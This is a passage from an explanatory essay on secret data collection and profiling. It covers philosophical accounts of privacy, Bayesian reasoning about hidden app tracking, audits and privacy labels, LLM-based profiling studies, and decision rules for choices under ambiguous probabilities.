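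This makes it harder to decide when to warn people. Suppose a charity persuades 10,000 people to stop sharing their location with a weather app, and each avoids $5 of expected harm, as in the earlier example, for a total of $50,000. If the warning also scares 100 of them away from looking up a medical problem, and this does each of them $600 of harm on average, it causes $60,000 of harm. The charity would then have done better not to warn anyone, even if the warning was accurate.

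These figures are invented, and the evidence on real warnings is mixed. The tracking articles in the Swiss experiment made people less comfortable. Stubenvoll and Binder (2024), in a study that Festic and colleagues summarise, taught Austrian students about data collection and found no significant effect on their behaviour. Students who had learned the facts also reported less of a chilling effect over time. Alarming stories may deter people while practical information doesn't, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

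A warning is more useful if it includes a specific step people can take. "Turn off location access for this app" lets people reduce the risk and carry on with everything else, while "Companies track everything you do" gives them nothing to change except their own behaviour. False alarms may also be hard to undo. Karpa's promise of encryption didn't make people more willing to answer, and in the research that Acquisti and colleagues describe, promises of confidentiality often made people say less.

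People who are never told about surveillance can't protect themselves or vote against it, so they aren't necessarily better off not knowing. Still, PRISM can hardly have chilled anyone who had never heard of it. If its operators had kept it secret forever and never misused the data, it would have caused neither kind of harm in the formula, though some philosophers think it could still have been wrong.

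### The undetected watcher

Suppose a man hides a camera in his neighbour's living room and watches her every evening for a year. He records nothing, tells nobody and treats her exactly as before. Then he removes the camera, and soon afterwards he dies. She never finds out. The argument from this case to profiling goes as follows:

1. The man wrongs his neighbour by watching her.
2. He doesn't harm her. She loses no money, feels no distress and lives just as she would have done anyway.
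3. So it is possible to wrong people by watching them without harming them.
4. Secret profiling is like the man's watching in whatever way makes the watching wrong.
5. So secret profiling can wrong people without harming them.
6. A calculation of expected harm counts only harm, so it leaves out this wrong, however accurate its probabilities are.

Most people accept the first premise, but what makes the watching wrong is less obvious. Stanley Benn, in *Privacy, Freedom, and Respect for Persons* (1971), argued that a secret watcher deceives people about their own situation. The woman decides what to do in her living room believing she is alone. The man has made that belief false and taken away her choice about whether to have an audience. Something similar may be true of weather app users who thought their location was used only for a forecast.

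The second premise depends on the assumption that nothing can harm people unless it affects their experiences or circumstances. Thomas Nagel rejected this in *Death* (1970), arguing that betrayal by friends seems bad for a person even if they never discover it. If Nagel is right, the man does harm his neighbour, and the calculation can include that harm. In the weather app example, the chance that someone buys the user's data and builds a profile is 0.4 × 0.25, or 10%. If the user would pay $100 to avoid being profiled, apart from any consequences, the expected harm doubles from $10 to $20. The added $10 does not depend on the chance of misuse.

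The fourth premise is probably the easiest to attack. The man looks at his neighbour, whereas a company may store data that nobody looks at, or let software process it. The company may also have no interest in the person as an individual. Whether these differences matter depends on what privacy is.

### Data that nobody looks at

Kevin Macnish, in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* (2018), imagines leaving a diary in a café and coming back to find it in the hands of a stranger who hasn't opened it. According to the *control account*, privacy is control over information about yourself, so the owner loses privacy as soon as the stranger can read the diary. According to the *access account*, which Macnish defends, the owner loses privacy only if someone reads it. Macnish accepts that collecting everyone's data may be wrong for other reasons, such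 as the danger that someone will abuse it, but he denies that it reduces anyone's privacy if the data goes unread.

Judith Jarvis Thomson raised a problem for the control account in *The Right to Privacy* (1975). If a neighbour invents a device that can see through walls, everyone nearby loses control over who can look at them. But the neighbour doesn't violate anyone's right to privacy until he points the device at a house. Defenders of control can reply that people have good reason to object to the device even while it is switched off, because they now depend on the neighbour's goodwill. Others have revised the account. Leonhard Menges, in *A Defense of Privacy as Control* (2021), argues that privacy depends on whether information, if it reaches others at all, reaches them *through you*. The diary owner would then keep their privacy until the stranger started reading.

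Whether an app has invaded someone's privacy depends on different facts under different accounts of privacy. Under the simple control account, it depends on whether the app collected their data without permission, and the probability of that may be quite high for a free app with advertising code. Under the access account, it depends on whether anyone looked at the data. That probability could be tiny, since no one has time to read the location histories of 50 million people.

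Suppose software reads a woman's data, works out that she is ill and raises her insurance premium, and no employee ever sees her file. If only people can access information, the access account has the awkward consequence that she has lost no privacy, even though she pays more. An access theorist could say that the company gains access through its software, but then has to explain why merely storing the data on the company's computers doesn't count as access.

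### Whether a guess can violate privacy

Profiling often produces information that nobody collected, as when Target inferred pregnancies from purchases. The customers had willingly let the store see what they bought, and it isn't obvious that a store violates anyone's rights by drawing inferences from information it already has.

Lauritz Munch argues in *Privacy Rights and 'Naked' Statistical Evidence* (2021) that inferring private information about someone from statistics can violate their right to privacy. Suppose one person uses an X-ray device to see what is in your safe, and another infers the contents from statistics about people like you. Both end up with the same private information, and you didn't agree to either method. If the methods are about equally reliable, Munch sees no necessary moral difference between them, so if the X-ray violates your right to privacy, the inference can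 too.

One objection to Munch's view is that it would make ordinary thinking a violation, since people constantly draw conclusions about each other. A colleague who notices that a woman has stopped drinking wine and keeps leaving for appointments may guess that she is pregnant. It would be strange to say that this guess violates her rights. A defender of Munch could answer that how someone reaches a conclusion matters, and that buying two years of shopping records to find out is more like using the X-ray device than like noticing that she has stopped drinking wine. That is plausible, but it means that the reliability of the inference can't be the only thing that matters.

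Munch's argument also covers only profiling whose inferences are about as reliable as looking at the information itself. Suppose that 10% of adults have diabetes, and that 30% of the people on a broker's "diabetes" list have it. People on the list are three times as likely as the average adult to have diabetes, but most of them don't, so a buyer learns much less from the list than from a medical record. Someone can still lose a job or a cheap insurance policy because of a wrong inference, but that is misuse, which the calculation already includes.

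For reliable inferences, the argument reaches even people who never shared any data, whom differential privacy doesn't protect.

### The rights-based objection and the consequentialist reply

If profiling violates a right, weighing its harms against its benefits may be the wrong way to judge it. Suppose a thousand strangers would enjoy watching the woman in her living room. Hardly anyone would say that their enjoyment counts in favour of the camera, or that the camera becomes acceptable once the audience is big enough. In the same way, a company can't justify secretly profiling its customers by showing that they gain more from better-targeted ads than they lose from the profiling, because it needs their permission.

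Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, can reply that the case of the undetected watcher is misleading. In *Privacy and Perfect Voyeurism* (2009), Tony Doyle accepts that there is nothing wrong with watching that nobody ever discovers or makes public. But real voyeurs do get caught and recordings do leak, so people have good reason to condemn all voyeurs. The man with the camera couldn't be certain that his neighbour wouldn't find it, so he put her at risk, much like a drunk driver who happens to get home safely. On this view, his act was wrong because of the expected harm, even though no harm followed.

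This reply implies that watching is less wrong the better the voyeur hides it, so that a man with a perfect camera does almost nothing wrong while a clumsy one behaves terribly. But most people would say that both had wronged the woman, and some would think the skilled one was worse. Doyle has to answer that these reactions developed in a world without perfect cameras and can't be trusted in a story about one.

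Consequentialists have a better reply when the question is about policy. One man can keep his watching secret, but a law that lets companies profile people without telling them is public. Everyone would know that it might be happening to them, as in the panopticon, and some would hold back. A rule that allowed only harmless secret watching would therefore cause harm. Consequentialists can also treat being watched as bad in itself and give it a weight, like the $100 above. But they then concede that the chance of misuse isn't all that matters, and if enough strangers enjoyed watching, their enjoyment could still outweigh the harm of being watched.

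Appealing to rights doesn't remove the need to estimate probabilities either. A shop that keeps its customers' addresses creates some chance that an employee will snoop. Nobody could run a delivery service if every such chance violated a right, but if only large chances do, someone has to estimate how large they are. The user of the weather app has the same problem, because people can have a right against secret profiling without knowing whether it is happening.

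The rights-based argument also applies more directly to the company than to the user. If secret profiling is wrong, the company has a reason to stop, and a regulator has a reason to make it ask first. It is less clear that the user has a reason to spend $20 a year on another app just to prevent a wrong they will never notice. Some people would pay on principle, while others would reasonably object to paying for something the company already owes them.

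## Estimating the probability of collection that cannot be seen

Whether secret profiling is a harm, a wrong or both, people deciding what to do about it need some idea of how likely it is. They can rarely see the first stage, collection, but evidence can still change their estimate of it. *Bayes' rule* gives the size of the change:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence, if the app shares data) ÷ P(evidence, if it doesn't)

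Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that an app secretly shares data. If it does, the user has a 5% chance of noticing within a year. (These figures are invented.) Out of 1,000 such apps, 500 would be sharing data, and users would notice 25 of those and miss 475. The 500 apps that don't share data would also show no sign of it. So 475 of the 975 apps that look clean after a year are sharing data, and the user's estimate falls from 50% to about 49% after a year without any sign.

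Suppose instead that an expert finds nothing after auditing the app with a method that catches 90% of hidden sharing. Only 50 of the 500 apps that share data would pass, along with all 500 that don't. The chance that this app is sharing data falls to 50 in 550, or about 9%.

The user and the expert both found nothing, but only the expert was likely to find hidden collection if it existed. Finding nothing is evidence against hidden collection only to the extent that the search could have detected it. Waiting longer helps only if each year brings a new chance of noticing. With a 5% chance each year, ten years without noticing anything would lower the estimate to 37%. Further waiting does not lower the estimate if the app shares data in a way its users can never see.

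### What an audit can miss

An audit that only watches the traffic leaving a phone can't detect a company passing the data on from its own servers. If half of all hidden sharing happens that way, a test that catches 90% of the other half catches 45% overall. If the estimated probability of hidden sharing was 50% before the test, a clean result lowers it to about 35%. It would fall to about 9% if the test caught 90% of all hidden sharing.

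Researchers who measure the web can't see all data collection either. HTTP Archive, a project that scans millions of web pages, found far fewer outside companies on the typical page than a year earlier. This drop may not mean less tracking. HTTP Archive points out that websites increasingly disguise outside trackers as part of the site, or send data to them through the site's own server. Its scanner also doesn't scroll, so it misses anything that loads further down the page.

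Audits also go out of date. Aleem, Cavusoglu and Benbasat (2017), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Antecedents and Consequences of Privacy Uncertainty*, distinguish the facts a seller hides before someone gets an app from what the seller does with the data afterwards. In their survey experiment, what the seller might secretly do later was the bigger source of uncertainty. An audit can't rule that out. If one in ten honest apps starts sharing data in the year after its audit, the 9% rises to 18%.

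App store approval is much weaker evidence than an audit. Apple and Google review what developers say about their data practices. But neither can check what happens on a developer's servers, as Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*. An app that sells data from its servers is about as likely to pass the review as one that doesn't, so approval should hardly change the estimated probability that an app sells data this way.

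### Phones that seem to listen

Many people believe their phones listen to their conversations to choose ads. Their usual evidence is an uncanny ad, such as one for kayaks the morning after they mentioned kayaks at dinner.

Suppose an ad like that has a probability of 0.6 if phones listen and 0.4 if they don't. The second figure is high because advertisers have other ways to guess. The person may have looked at lakeside cottages last week, or a friend at the table may have searched for kayaks on the same wifi. Someone who starts with a 1% belief in listening should then move to

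(0.01 × 0.6) ÷ (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.4) ≈ 1.5%

The ad is very weak evidence that phones listen. People also tend to forget the conversations that no matching ad followed. On these figures, the probability that no matching ad follows a conversation is 0.4 if phones listen and 0.6 if they don't, so one such conversation exactly cancels the evidence from one matching ad. Someone who sees ten uncanny ads can't simply multiply their effects, since one browsing history may explain all ten.

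A planned test would give better evidence. Someone could pick a random product they have never searched for or bought and talk about it near the phone. If the chance of seeing an ad for it is only 1% when the phone isn't listening, seeing one would raise the 1% belief that the phone is listening to about 38%. Seeing no ad would lower that belief to about 0.4%.

In a much larger test, *Panoptispy* (2018), Elleen Pan and colleagues studied 17,260 Android apps and found none that secretly recorded sound and sent it out. They did find apps sending pictures and videos of the user's screen to other companies, which hardly anyone had suspected. Software rather than people operated the apps, and the researchers were looking for media files, so they could have missed speech that an app had already turned into text. Apple and Google have since added an indicator that appears on screen when an app uses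 the microphone. This makes secret listening more likely to be noticed, so the lack of confirmed cases is stronger evidence against it than it was in 2018.

The best evidence on the other side seemed to come from marketers. Cox Media Group, an American media company, and two smaller firms advertised a service called "Active Listening", which they said used AI to pick up conversations from smart devices and target ads. In 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the service used no voice data and that the firms were reselling email lists from other data brokers at a large markup. The firms agreed to pay $930,000 in total, and the FTC made the settlements final in August, according to MLex's *US FTC finalizes orders with Cox, two other firms* (2026).

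The firms had a reason to claim they could listen, whether or not it was true, because the claim helped them sell email lists. That should have made people cautious about the advertising from the start. The case doesn't prove that no company listens, but it discredits the best-known example of a company saying it did.

### How common tracking is

Both calculations need a starting figure, such as the 50% for the app or the 1% for listening. One way to choose it is to use the *base rate*, which is how often something happens in similar cases.

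The base rate of tracking on websites is high. HTTP Archive's *Privacy* found at least one outside tracker on 75% of pages in 2025. Google was present on 61% of pages and Facebook on 22%. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) found that 61% of sites across ten countries connected to advertising trackers. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) found that 84% of the websites its researchers visited in May 2025 sent out at least one "extended identifier", a code that ad companies use to recognise the same person in different places, sometimes across several devices.

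If 75% of pages contain a tracker, someone who visits ten unrelated pages has about a one in a million chance of encountering none. Web users therefore have little reason to estimate whether anyone collects data about them. They are still uncertain about which companies do and what happens to the data.

Trackers are also common in apps. An older study cited in *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) found a tracker owned by Google's parent company in 88% of apps. But a tracker in an app's code might never send anything, so tests of the data apps actually send are more useful. In *The TCF doesn't really A(A)ID* (2026), Morel, Santos and colleagues examined 4,482 popular Android apps and identified 576 that used the European ad industry's standard system for asking consent. Of the apps they analysed from this group, 66% sent the phone's advertising ID, a code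 unique to the device, without consent. In a separate test, 55% sent it before the user touched the consent banner.

For location data, the best evidence comes from leaks and lawsuits. In one case, a journalist from the German news site netzpolitik.org got a free sample from an American data broker. It contained 380 million locations from a single day in 2024, linked to 47 million advertising IDs, according to Pixel Envy's *New Data Set Reveals 40,000 Apps Behind Location Tracking*. The sample included data from roughly 40,000 apps, among them Wetter Online, Germany's most popular weather app. heise online's *Location tracking is widespread* reports that some of Wetter Online's location data was strikingly precise.

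Other brokers have worked on a similar scale. Radway and colleagues note that Gravy Analytics held data on about a billion devices. Kochava collected and sold precise locations from hundreds of millions of devices, according to White & Case's *FTC settles with data broker Kochava over sale of sensitive location data*. The FTC alleged that Kochava linked locations to names, home addresses and phone numbers (Bloomberg Government, *FTC to Ban Kochava From Selling Sensitive Location Data*, 2026). A settlement proposed in May 2026 would require Kochava to get people's consent before selling data about sensitive places such as clinics. Kochava neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the law firm Willkie (2026).

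These cases show that the trade is very large. They don't give the probability that a particular app takes part, because nobody knows how many apps supply data to brokers whose files haven't leaked.

### What privacy labels are worth

Users can't test an app's traffic themselves, but they can read its privacy label, a short summary in the app store of what the app collects and shares. Developers write these labels, which are often wrong.

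*Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, 2026) compared the labels of 6,051 Android apps with the same apps' privacy policies. Over 90% of the apps had at least one mismatch, partly because each app was compared on 28 disclosures, covering the collection and sharing of 14 types of data. About a third of the individual disclosures disagreed. Some of the mismatches must be false, because Khatun and Bello used a language model to read the policies, and in a check on 100 apps about 9% of the data types it listed as collected were wrong. *PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) used a different method and found discrepancies in 53% of 7,770 popular games and 61% of 1,711 other apps.

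A mismatch between a label and a policy doesn't show which is right. In Khatun and Bello's sample, labels usually left out something that the policy mentioned. The label may omit data that is really collected, or a cautious lawyer may have written a very broad policy. Silva and colleagues therefore also searched the games' code for possible requests for sensitive data. The policies covered 67% of these requests and the labels only 36%, though code that could request a location, for example, may never run.

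Tests of running apps avoid that problem. Silva and colleagues cite one by Arkalakis and colleagues, which found that 81% of nearly 5,000 Android apps misreported their data practices in their labels. *AVP-Inspect* (2026) applied a similar test to apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset. In 63% of the violations it found, the label didn't mention the type of data. Labels that explicitly denied collecting something were wrong much more often about data taken by outside companies' code than about data taken by the developer's own. As with BidMachine, the developers may not have known about the collection.

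An unreliable label can still be useful. Suppose half of all apps share data, and a clean label, meaning one that lists no sharing, appears on every app that doesn't share and on 40% of those that do. Among 1,000 apps, 700 would have clean labels, and 200 of those would share data. A clean label would then lower the estimated chance of sharing from 50% to 29%, which is a smaller drop than a good audit achieves but a far larger one than a year of noticing nothing. A label that discloses sharing is stronger evidence, because developers have little reason to report sharing that they don't do.

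### Choosing what to compare an app with

The base rate for the free weather app depends on the group of apps it is compared with, called the *reference class*. Morel and colleagues cite a study of 86,000 Android apps from 2021 and 2022, in which 28% sent out personal data without explicit consent. In their own, narrower group of popular apps with a standard consent banner, the figure was 66%. The weather app is an Android app and may also belong to the narrower group, so either number could apply.

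A narrower class is usually more relevant but has fewer cases. The narrowest class here, weather apps, includes Wetter Online and the Weather Channel app, both of which appear in stories about location data. These stories don't show that all weather apps sell it. Journalists and city attorneys don't publicise the apps that handle location data well, so the known cases aren't a fair sample.

A better method is to start with a broad class of apps and then adjust for what is known about the app in question. Suppose 28% of apps in the class share data, and advertising code is three times as common in those apps as in the rest. Finding such code in the app raises the estimated probability that it shares data to about 54%. Someone who starts with only apps that contain advertising code shouldn't make this adjustment, because the starting figure already accounts for the code.

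The outcome measured has to match the one being estimated as well. An app can send an advertising ID without consent but not sell the user's location, or the reverse. So neither 28% nor 66% can simply replace the invented 40% chance of a sale in the earlier calculation, though they do show that a figure of that size isn't far-fetched.

### Cheaper profiling

The evidence so far has been about data collection. The risk of being profiled also depends on how likely someone is to build a profile from the data, and language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are changing that likelihood.

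Radway and colleagues built an app that sent people's calendars, contacts, current location and ten of their photos to two freely available language models. The models produced five guesses about each person in under three minutes. The 465 participants rated 49% of the guesses as accurate, 17% as somewhat accurate and 31% as inaccurate to some degree. About one guess in nine concerned physical or mental health. One accurate guess identified a person's ADHD and the drug they took for it.

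Radway and colleagues compare this with a study in which major data brokers were right about people's age group and gender only 24% of the time. But their system could choose what to guess and picked the guesses it rated most likely to be right, while the brokers had to answer a fixed question. About a quarter of the system's guesses also referred to "you or someone close to you", which is easier to get right. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) offers a fairer comparison, because people and models guessed the same 12 traits from the same invented social media profiles. The best model was right 54% of the time and people 36%.

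Models can also work out who wrote something under a pseudonym. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their real names, removed the names and links, and asked an AI agent to identify each person by searching the web. It identified 226 correctly (67%), named the wrong person for 25, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users had never tried to hide, so they were probably much easier to find than most people who write under pseudonyms.

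The error rate also depends on how many of the writers can be found at all. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for precision, the share of named people who are the right ones:

precision = (π × TPR) ÷ (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

Here π is the share of writers who are in the set of people being searched. For a writer in the set, TPR is the chance that the system picks the right person, and FMR is the chance that it picks a wrong one. For a writer outside the set, FPIR is the chance that it picks anyone.

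Suppose, for illustration, that a system correctly identifies 50% of writers who are in the set, names the wrong person for 5% of them, and names someone for 2% of writers who are not in the set. If every writer is in the set, 91% of the names it gives are correct. If only 1 in 100 is, this precision falls to 20%, and four out of five people it names are strangers, much as on the no-fly list. A careful attacker can raise precision by accepting only matches in which the system is very confident. Lermen and colleagues calculate that even if only 1 writer in 10,000 had a match, this approach would find 9% of those matches at 90% precision. But that would require a false alarm rate of around one in a million, and they tested only 5,000 profiles without a match, too few to measure a rate that low.

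Other results are less alarming. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had an AI agent try to identify who wrote 1,000 news articles. The true author was in its list of 20 candidates 1.2% of the time when it used web search and its own knowledge, and 78% of the time when it had a prepared database of writers and samples of their work. The danger is therefore greatest from organisations that already hold a lot of data. The study used a model from April 2025, and today's models are much stronger, so the 1.2% figure may already be too low.

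Cheaper analysis can raise the probability of being profiled even if it is no more accurate than a human investigator's. A company will usually build a profile only if it expects to gain more than the profile costs. Suppose it holds posts by a million pseudonymous customers, and that identifying a customer is worth $1,000 each for 1,000 of them and $10 each for the rest. If an investigator charges $200 a person, the company identifies only the valuable 1,000, and the average customer has a 0.1% chance of being profiled. If analysis costs $4 a person instead, it is worth trying to identify all of them. The probability of profiling, given collection, rises from 0.1% to nearly 100%, even though the company hasn't collected any more data.

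The chance that any one profile is misused may fall at the same time, because most of the new profiles are of people the company has little interest in. So the total risk needn't rise a thousandfold. The change is also smaller for data that computers could already sort easily, such as the weather app's location records. It is largest for photos, calendars and forum posts, which used to need a human reader.

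### Paranoia and complacency

People who suspect hidden collection are often called paranoid, which is fair if they treat a lack of evidence as proof of how well a company hides things. An honest app is at least as likely to pass an audit as one that shares data, so a clean result can only lower the estimated probability of hidden collection or leave it unchanged. People who dismiss the possibility are often called complacent, and the charge is fair when they assume they would have noticed something they had only a 5% chance of noticing.

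In March 2013 James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, told a Senate hearing that the NSA did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. In June a leaked court order showed that the phone company Verizon was giving the agency its customers' call records every day. Newspapers had reported a similar programme in 2006, so people who suspected one had good grounds. Clapper's denial was very weak evidence that no such programme existed, since an official would probably deny a secret programme whether or not it was real.

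The most extreme guesses were also wrong. The call records contained numbers and times, not what people said. The Washington Post reported in February 2014 that the agency was collecting less than 30% of Americans' call records, partly because it had struggled to keep up with mobile phones. Nobody had systematically recorded what people believed before the leaks, so we can't tell how far off the typical estimate was. The disclosures are also a biased sample of suspicions, because leaked documents can only confirm suspicions about programmes that exist.

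The same person can make both mistakes. Someone might worry that their phone is listening through its microphone, for which the evidence is poor, while letting a dozen free apps read their location. Pixel Envy, a technology blog, argues that Cox Media Group's false claims made this problem worse by exploiting a popular suspicion and drawing attention away from what data companies really do.

Hidden collection is rarely revealed, so people seldom find out whether their estimates were accurate. Leaked lists of apps, like the one from the Gravy Analytics hack, are a partial exception. A person could write down the probability that a broker has data from each app on their phone, then check which apps are on the list. Finding an app there is strong evidence that a broker had data from it, but not finding it is much weaker evidence that none did, because the list comes from only one broker.

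## Deciding when the probability is known only as a range

Audits, leaks and base rates can tell people something about collection, but much less about how often a profile leads to misuse. Suppose the most that the weather app user can honestly say is that this chance lies somewhere between 2% and 10%. If the other figures stay the same, with the paid app halving the harm for $20 a year, the yearly costs are:

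| | Expected cost if misuse is 2% | Expected cost if misuse is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Free app | $10 | $50 |
| Paid app | $25 | $45 |

The range includes probabilities above and below the 8% break-even point, so either app could be cheaper. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, but these rules lead to different choices here. Theorists disagree about whether an unknown probability calls for a special rule at all.

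### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) started the modern dispute. It describes two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. One has 50 of each colour, and the mix in the other is unknown. A player chooses an urn and wins $100 for drawing a red ball. Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred the 50–50 urn, which would make sense if they suspected that the other urn was short of red balls. But they also preferred the 50–50 urn when the prize was for drawing black, and the other urn can't be short of both colours.

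A second version uses a single urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People choose one bet from each pair:

- $100 if the ball is red, or $100 if it is black
- $100 if the ball is red or yellow, or $100 if it is black or yellow

Most people chose red from the first pair and "black or yellow" from the second. Let b be the probability of black. The first choice implies that b is less than 1/3. In the second pair, "black or yellow" has a probability of 2/3 and "red or yellow" has a probability of 1 − b, so the second choice implies that b is more than 1/3, which contradicts the first.

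The pattern violates what the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle. If two options have the same result in some event, that event shouldn't affect the choice between them. A yellow ball pays nothing on either bet in the first pair and $100 on either bet in the second, so it shouldn't make people switch from red to black. Savage had proved that anyone who obeys this principle and a few others acts as if they had one definite probability for every event. Yet Savage himself violated the principle when Ellsberg tried the bets on him, and he stuck to his choices.

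Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, defend people who decline to give an exact probability. They imagine someone who sees a poster for a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites", knows neither word, and has to say how likely it is that all cydophines are abordites. This person could answer 72.3% without contradicting themselves, but they would be pretending to know something. A health official would face the same problem in deciding on a vaccine that will prevent some babies' deaths and cause others, in unknown numbers. The official would find it hard to tell bereaved parents that the decision rested on an arbitrary probability.

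A single number also can't show how much evidence supports it. Someone who has seen a coin land heads about half the time in a hundred tosses will put the chance of heads on the next toss at 50%, but so may someone who knows nothing about a possibly bent coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes this as a difference in the weight of the evidence. Giving the second coin a range, such as 0 to 100%, shows that difference.

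### The case against ranges

The philosopher Adam Elga argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) that perfectly rational people always have a single probability. He imagines offering someone two bets on a claim H, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5. Suppose someone puts the probability of H between 10% and 80% and judges each bet by its worst expected result. If H is 80% likely, Bet A loses $5 on average. If H is 10% likely, Bet B loses $7.50 on average. So this person turns down both bets and misses a sure $5. Someone with a single probability for H would never turn down both, because they would refuse Bet A only if that probability were above 60% and Bet B only if it were below 40%.

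One reply is that the person should have considered the bets together, since the two combined always pay $5 and so pass any worst-case test. That works in Elga's example, where the person knows about both offers from the start. It helps less with real privacy choices, which tend to come one at a time and years apart.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, point out that people who make Ellsberg's choices can refuse free information. Suppose someone has bet on "black or yellow" in the 90-ball urn, with a known 2/3 chance of winning. After the draw, a helper offers to say whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, to let them switch from black to red. Once yellow is ruled out, the chance of red is between 1/3 and 1, while the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3, so a cautious person would switch. But anyone who plans to switch is in effect betting on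 "red or yellow", the ambiguous bet they wanted to avoid. If they foresee this, they will ask the helper not to tell them whether the ball is yellow.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that this person wants to avoid the temptation to switch. If they could bind themselves to stay with black, hearing about yellow would do them no harm. Because they can't, they give up the information in order to keep to their plan, much as a dieter might avoid walking past a bakery. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people should find such behaviour embarrassing, but Siniscalchi doesn't, and it's hard to see what further evidence could settle the disagreement.

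Al-Najjar and Weinstein's own explanation of Ellsberg's results matters more for privacy. Outside the laboratory, an opponent often controls the unknown odds, as when a hustler fills the urn after hearing which colour you want. Caution is sensible there, and people may carry the habit into experiments where nobody is cheating. A company that sells location data is rather like the hustler, because it has some control over how often misuse happens, knows more about it than the user does, and makes more money if the user says yes. So even someone who thinks Ellsberg's subjects were mistaken can defend some caution about the weather app. They could also be cautious without any special rule, by setting their single estimate nearer to 10% than to 2%.

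### Maxmin

Under the *maxmin* rule, a user compares each option's worst expected result across the range and picks the option whose worst result is best. The name is short for "maximising the minimum", though with costs it means minimising the maximum. The highest expected cost is $50 for the free app and $45 for the paid app, so a user who follows maxmin pays for the app.

The main objection to maxmin is that the decision depends entirely on one end of the range. If the range ran from 2% to 7%, the worst results would be $35 for the free app and $37.50 for the paid one, and the user would keep the free app. So someone who adopts maxmin to avoid inventing a probability still has to decide whether the highest credible probability is above 8%. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, find the same problem in public planning, where rules of this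 kind often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

They also describe what happens when one scenario is terrible whatever anyone does. Suppose the user thinks of a possible hack that would cost them $500 with the free app and $499 with the paid one. Under maxmin, the user should now pay to save $1 in that disaster, even if paying would leave them $15 worse off in every other case.

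Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, answers part of this by insisting that the range be based on data and plausible assumptions, not stretched to include every imaginable harm. Gilboa and colleagues defend two reasonable ways to act when no probability is justified: assume the worst case, or follow a default by carrying on as before unless there is good reason to change. They admit that neither is perfectly rational. The worst-case rule, maxmin, violates the sure-thing principle, and a default favours whatever is already in place. For example, a user who follows the default keeps the free app if it came with the phone, but keeps the paid one if they subscribed last year.

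### Minimax regret

*Regret* is how much more an option costs than the best available option would have cost at the same probability:

regret of an option at m = its cost at m − lowest cost of any option at m

Under the *minimax regret* rule, the user picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how much more an option costs than the cheapest one. The paid app costs $15 more than the free app if the chance of misuse is 2%, but $5 less if it is 10%. The largest regret is therefore $15 for the paid app and $5 for the free one, so the user keeps the free app.

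This rule handles the hack better, because choosing the free app costs only $1 more in that scenario. Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on invented problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, whose costs were random numbers between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 when choosing by worst cost and 0.329 when using minimax regret. The difference is small, and picking the option with the lowest average cost would have beaten both rules, because the test scored them by average cost.

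The usual objection is that an option nobody chooses can change the recommendation. Suppose the user hears of a service that prevents all sales of their data and costs $30 whatever the chance of misuse. At 10% the service is now the cheapest option, and the free app's regret there rises from $5 to $20. The service's largest regret is also $20, because at 2% it costs $20 more than the free app. The paid app's largest regret is still $15, so the rule now recommends the paid app. Its seller could therefore win customers by publicising a more expensive service that hardly anyone buys. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms bidding for public projects could manipulate the rule in the same way.

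Defenders can answer that the $30 service is relevant because it would be the best choice if the probability of misuse were 10%. Hearing about it tells the user that choosing the free app would be a bigger mistake in that case than they had realised. An option that isn't the best at any probability can't change the recommendation. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) includes a condition of this kind among its axioms for a version of minimax regret that also lets people stick to their plans as new information arrives. Whether the answer is convincing probably depends on whether you think a missed opportunity is a loss.

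Minimax regret can also favour a mixture, as Manski shows for planners who choose on behalf of many people. Suppose an employer picks the weather app for 1,000 staff. Giving everyone the free app could cost $5 a person too much, and giving everyone the paid app could cost $15 a person too much. The largest possible regret is smallest when 250 people get the paid app, averaging $3.75 a person at either end of the range. Mixing limits the damage from both possible mistakes, overpaying for protection and going without it. Under maxmin, all 1,000 would still get the paid app.

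### Hurwicz's rule

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between the worst and best cases. His rule gives the worst case a weight w, between 0 and 1, and the best case the rest:

score = w × worst cost + (1 − w) × best cost

The user picks the option with the lowest score. The free app scores 10 + 40w and the paid app scores 25 + 20w, so the user picks the paid app only if w is above 0.75, which is quite pessimistic.

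The rule answers the complaint that maxmin is too pessimistic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) repeats. But w measures a person's optimism or pessimism, and no evidence about weather apps can show what it should be. Two users with the same information could choose differently because one is more optimistic. A defender of the rule could say that people do differ in this way, and that it is better to state the difference openly than to hide it in an invented probability.

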